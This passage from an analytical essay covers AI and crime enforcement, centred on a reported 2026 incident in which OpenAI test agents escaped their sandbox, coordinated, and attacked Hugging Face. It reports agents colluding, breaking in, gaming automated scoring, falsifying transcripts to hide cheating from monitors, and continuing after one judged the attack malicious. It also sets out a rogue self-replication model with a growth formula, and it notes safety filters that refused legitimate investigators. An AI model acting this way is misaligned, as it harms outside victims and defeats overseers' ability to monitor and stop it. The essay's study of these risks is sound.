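Talking to a bot doesn't keep an operator with thousands of instances from his next victim, because he can start another instance. A conversation of 1,000 messages with the bot would cost him about $10 at a cent per message, and whoever runs the bot may pay just as much.

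Bots can still make small frauds unprofitable. Suppose 99 of every 100 people who seem to respond are bots, and each conversation costs the operator $10. He then spends $1,000 to reach one real victim, so he loses money on any fraud worth less than that. This would offset some of the fall in costs that makes poorer victims worth attacking. However, he will try to detect the bots early, and a bot he detects after ten messages costs him only ten cents.

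The information a bot collects may be more useful than the fraudster's time it wastes. A fraudster eventually has to say where to send the money, and a bank that learns the account number from a bot can freeze the account before a real victim pays into it. A bot could also plant a marker of the kind Chocron and colleagues designed, which investigators could then look for in a model provider's records. Both uses depend on banks and providers responding quickly, since the fraudster may move on within hours.

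### When more enforcement does harm

A state that could investigate everything might be worse to live in than one that can't. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents discover and punish even the most minor offences. People sometimes break an unjust law to change it, and that would become much harder. Someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before a judge heard the challenge.

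Police can cause some of this harm even when enforcement is far from perfect. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes how AI could search hours of drone and traffic-camera footage from a protest in minutes, letting police identify someone who took part long after it ended. In the past, the work of watching the footage protected most protesters, regardless of what the law allowed.

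Wrongful accusations could also grow with the number of cases. Suppose software named a suspect in each of the 1.2 million frauds recorded in a year and was right 95 per cent of the time. It would name the wrong person in 60,000 cases, nearly eleven times the number of fraud charges now brought in a year. If an officer spent five hours checking each name, the checks would take six million hours, as many as the government hopes to free with AI.

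Some AI errors are easy to catch. The Jeff-alytics Podcast's *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* recounts how a Utah department's software wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A false report that someone has a history of violence is far more dangerous because it sounds true. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor interviewed by The Spokesman-Review, fears that police will ask an AI for the likeliest suspect and then work backwards to see if it was right. An officer who starts with a suspect may give too much weight to evidence that fits that person.

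Whoever controls the agents can also choose whom they investigate. Kolt worries that some governments would use the agents against political opponents, and that AI companies might enforce some laws and overlook others to suit their business. Individual officers already misuse the tools they have. In April 2026, a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using police databases and number-plate cameras to follow his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals.

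### What defenders say

Companies and police forces reply that AI assists officers and leaves the decisions to them. Mark43, which sells report-writing software to American police, keeps a log of what its AI does. Flock Safety, which supplied the cameras in the Costa Mesa case, says misuse is rare and its permanent logs help expose it. The Home Office promises independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a public register of the AI tools that police use.

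A log can deter an officer who knows that someone will read it, which a paper file could not do, but the product has to record the right things. In a separate investigation of Draft One, the EFF found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written and which the officer had. A defence lawyer who wants to question an officer about a sentence needs to know who wrote it. California and Utah now require police to disclose when they use AI to write reports, which helps, but a general notice doesn't show which sentences the AI wrote.

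Defenders also point out that weak enforcement has victims. Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that supports PoliceAI, complains that the loudest voices focus on the technology's risks and neglect its power to protect people. He has a point about fraud, where England and Wales are nowhere near perfect enforcement. Letting fraudsters escape does little for the freedom of a pensioner who has lost her savings.

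The dangers depend a great deal on what police search. Pooling data about the whole population adds a lot to the state's power, while reading a suspect's laptop faster, with a warrant, adds little to its power over anyone else. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for a huge increase in sharing between forces, and for tools from the software company Palantir to analyse data from mobile phones.

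Police have to pool some data, because nobody can link a thousand £50 frauds while the reports sit in separate systems. Fraud reports and the payment accounts named in them would be enough to start with, so police wouldn't need to add footage of protests or records of where everyone has driven. A judge could decide case by case whether they needed more.

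## When there is no operator to arrest

Case linkage, faster evidence orders and AI tools for detectives all help police find the person behind thousands of offences. Finding him achieves little if a state protects him. If his agents did things he never ordered, finding him may not settle who is to blame. And if agents could keep themselves running without an operator, there would be nobody to find. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

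### An operator whom a state protects

Attribution can succeed and still lead to no arrest, as with the state-sponsored groups whose campaigns Anthropic traced. A government can refuse to hand over its own hackers, and its backing also frees them from some of the limits on ordinary criminals. Spies who steal documents don't have to sell them or recruit money mules, so cutting off payments doesn't stop them. Other countries can still close the group's accounts and servers, but beyond that they have to put pressure on the government. Hart's doubt about sanctions between unequal states applies here, especially when a powerful country attacks a small one.

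In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asks readers to suppose that the models in that attack had belonged to a Chinese company. He expects the result would have been an international crisis. China might have replied, perhaps truthfully, that nobody ordered the attack. American investigators could not have checked without records held in China.

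### The Hugging Face attack as an investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment, separate from one another. But roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be.

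| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents under test reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its agents |
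| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and in its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Once OpenAI noticed the problem, attribution took about a day, but by then nine days had passed since the break-in began.

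Hugging Face, the victim, did a good deal of the investigation itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which AI agents helped staff analyse in hours instead of days. The first models the staff tried refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. In this case the attacking agents worked under fewer restrictions than the investigators, which is a problem for the symmetry argument. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

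Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. Three people could not read all of this material, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

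In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they did. A court that relied on such transcripts would want to compare them with the victim's logs.

### Without the developer's logs

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Even if OpenAI had noticed nothing or kept quiet, police might well have used court orders to trace the server name and storage account to OpenAI, though probably not in a day.

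Police would then have known which company's machines were involved, but not whether anyone there had ordered the attack. Hugging Face's investigators, working from outside, believed that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. The difference hardly matters to the victim, but the records of that reasoning would also be the best evidence of whether an employee had given the order.

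A dishonest operator could exploit this by telling his agents to steal a database, deleting the instruction and claiming that they had acted on their own. He would hold the records that might disprove his story. A law that made operators keep such records, and treated missing ones as evidence against them, would make the excuse less useful.

In other cases there might have been no investigation. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue* that two of the three had not noticed. Those two could not have reported the break-ins, so any investigation would effectively have depended on the developer's logs.

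### Whose crime was it?

Computer crime laws generally assume that a person meant to break in. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires an "intent to secure access" to a program or data. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap, since Parliament has not settled whether carelessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

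Cohen and colleagues think American law may reach further. Part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and with some connection to the outside world, could count as reckless. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Schneier asks how OpenAI's case differs.

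Morris released a program designed to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents. Under that part of the law, the damage can be reckless, but the break-in itself must be intentional. A prosecutor would probably struggle to show that OpenAI intended a break-in it had taken steps to prevent. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the break-in.

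Evidence of carelessness is easier to find. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were communicating and probing its network, but the staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They made some repairs, and testing resumed two days later. These facts are public because OpenAI published them. A less open company would hold most of the evidence of its own negligence and could keep it private.

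### What the authorities did

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and California served its own subpoena in October.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. Both are civil claims that don't depend on who intended the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK stresses that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

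The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may be open about one well-known attack but disclose much less about dozens that the public hasn't heard of.

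California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits METR used in its investigation. The court could count very differently. California's request for an order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests its models is probably more important than the penalties.

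Outsiders may also need a legal right to the evidence. A reader commenting on METR's post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader suggested that the law should compel companies that refuse such access to grant it after sufficiently serious incidents. This would solve much of the evidence problem for developers within the law's reach, but it would be slow. METR expects a full investigation of causes to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

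### Agents that support themselves

OpenAI could stop the agents in July because it ran the model behind them. Agents with no operator would have to run their own copy of a model and pay for the computers. No agents are confirmed to have done this on their own. METR considered how it might happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which is best read as a forecast.

In METR's scenario, agents start with a copy of a model's files, which might come from an open release, a theft or an escape. They earn money, possibly through fraud, spend it on computing and start more copies of themselves. METR estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market in business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager to redirect a payment, would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Without a legitimate business, they would struggle to buy many of the most advanced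 chips, but METR thought they could grow to a large population without those chips.

METR was pessimistic about shutting down the agents because they could spread so widely. A large population could run on many small groups of computers in different places, and METR concluded after consulting experts that competent agents could probably hide most of these groups. Shutting down one group would leave the rest running, and there would be no boss whose arrest would end the operation.

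Police might not need to find every copy, however. Suppose each instance earns *e* dollars a day and costs *c* to run, that starting another costs *k*, and that the authorities shut down a share *d* of the instances each day. If the agents reinvest everything, their number grows each day by roughly

(*e* − *c*)/*k* − *d*

The following model is much simpler than METR's, and its figures are invented. If an instance earns $30 a day, costs $20 to run and needs $200 to start a copy, the population grows by 5 per cent a day and doubles in two weeks. To make it shrink, investigators would have to find and shut down more than 5 per cent of instances a day, which is just over 50 when there are 1,000 but more than 5,000 when there are 100,000. Investigators with a fixed capacity would therefore have a reasonable chance of succeeding early on and very little chance later.

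Sceptics reply that lawful users would outspend such agents. Companies can buy the best chips openly, use newer models and afford to protect themselves. In the formula, competition for computing power raises running costs (*c*), and better-protected victims reduce earnings (*e*). Once running costs exceed earnings, the population of agents shrinks even if nobody is looking for them.

This is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents would come to dominate the economy. It is less reassuring for the police, because criminals do not need more money than the communities they steal from. If 1,000 instances each committed two frauds a day, they would commit 730,000 a year, about 60 per cent of the number recorded in England and Wales.

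The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the abilities a model would need to replicate on its own in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided replication into 20 kinds of task and tested five models on them. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded more often than not in 15 of the 20 kinds. Models could rent computers from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

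Those tests are well over a year old, and the conclusion may not hold for current models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face easily obtained other people's credentials and used outside services, and they worked together for days. But OpenAI was paying for the computers, so the agents did not have to earn money to keep running. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that agents can escape a test than that they could keep themselves running afterwards.

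### Who would respond

It is unclear which agency would shut down AI agents that nobody runs. Police cybercrime units are an obvious choice because the agents would probably break the law online, but most police methods are meant to identify a suspect. Military cyber units may be able to act faster and across borders, but they would risk damaging computers in another country without its consent. Britain's AI Security Institute understands the models well, but it does research and testing. An international body would suit the problem best but would probably take the longest to create.

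It is also uncertain how police would first learn of such agents. If the agents supported themselves through freelance programming or selling software, no victim would have a reason to call the police. The problem seems more likely to begin with agents that commit crimes from computers somebody else pays for than with a self-supporting population, and in those cases the company running them can act first.

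Even that company may be slow to respond. California alleges that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until staff intervened. Regular drills would expose such delays. They could also settle in advance who has the authority to switch off a rented server that honest customers are using too.

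### Agents that refuse to commit crimes

The threat of prison works on operators, so it can't prevent offences that no operator chose. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the restraint into the agent itself, so that it serves its users loyally but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its user. A henchman can seem law-abiding, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that police have no reason to search his car.

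O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that respect those duties. They care most about obedience to the core of criminal and constitutional law and don't expect perfect obedience to every regulation. They argue most strongly for applying the requirement to agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when it would be justified elsewhere. Fines and lawsuits after the fact could discourage the use of agents that break the law for their users. In high-stakes settings, anyone wanting to use an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

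This would shift much of enforcement from pursuing offences to shaping how models are designed. Testing a model once, before release, covers every instance of it. This approach would also give agents something like the moral restraint that Tyler found in most people.

The average AI model's tendency to refuse criminal requests protects the public much less than the average person's does. A burglar looking for accomplices has to find them among his neighbours, most of whom will refuse, but someone looking for an AI agent can pick the one capable model that won't refuse and start a thousand copies of it.

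A developer who ignores the requirement is the easier of the two obvious exceptions to handle. Few companies can build the most capable models, so a government has few to inspect, and it can fine violators or keep their agents out of public service. But if the developer is in a country that won't cooperate, the government again faces an offender whom a state protects.

Open-weight models are harder to police because anyone with the files can retrain a model until it stops refusing, and inspecting the original developer later won't change those copies. *Law-Following AI* suggests technical measures to keep AI henchmen, meaning agents that would break the law for their users, off large-scale computing infrastructure. These measures, like identity checks on cloud customers, would probably miss an operator who rents only a few machines.

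The July attack exposes further difficulties. Developers run models without the usual safeguards to learn what they can do when they don't refuse, and those versions can get out. Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least one judged it malicious and took no part, but that didn't stop the other 700. Refusals can also obstruct the wrong people, as Hugging Face's investigators found. A useful law-following agent would have to distinguish investigators from attackers, who have every reason to claim to be investigators.

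### Do theories of human crime fit machines?

Criminologists have mostly treated AI as a tool for their own research or for offenders. In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Gian Maria Campedelli argues that they should also study how AI agents behave towards one another. He asks whether machines will simply mimic people, whether theories of human crime will be enough to explain their behaviour, which crimes will change first and what this will mean for policing.

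He also distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from accepted norms, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule of any kind, and criminal behaviour, which the criminal law punishes. By these definitions, the agents' unapproved messages to each other in July were deviant. Their break-in was the kind of act that criminal law forbids, even if no person had the intent needed for a conviction. The distinction helps investigators because deviant behaviour can be an early warning. OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

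METR's findings give a first, limited answer to Campedelli's question about theory. Much as in a human gang, one agent took on the role of organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. But agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the rest, and few human accomplices would give up their own share that way.

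The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating. Many of them responded by working on ways to hide it, including altering the transcripts. A theory of deterrence like Kleiman's would instead predict less cheating from agents that expected to be caught. Human offenders hide evidence too, but they also fear prison, and these agents had nothing comparable to lose. One incident, in a test that set some of them impossible tasks, can't establish how agents behave in general. But it suggests that monitoring alone may teach agents to conceal an offence when nothing else restrains them from committing it.
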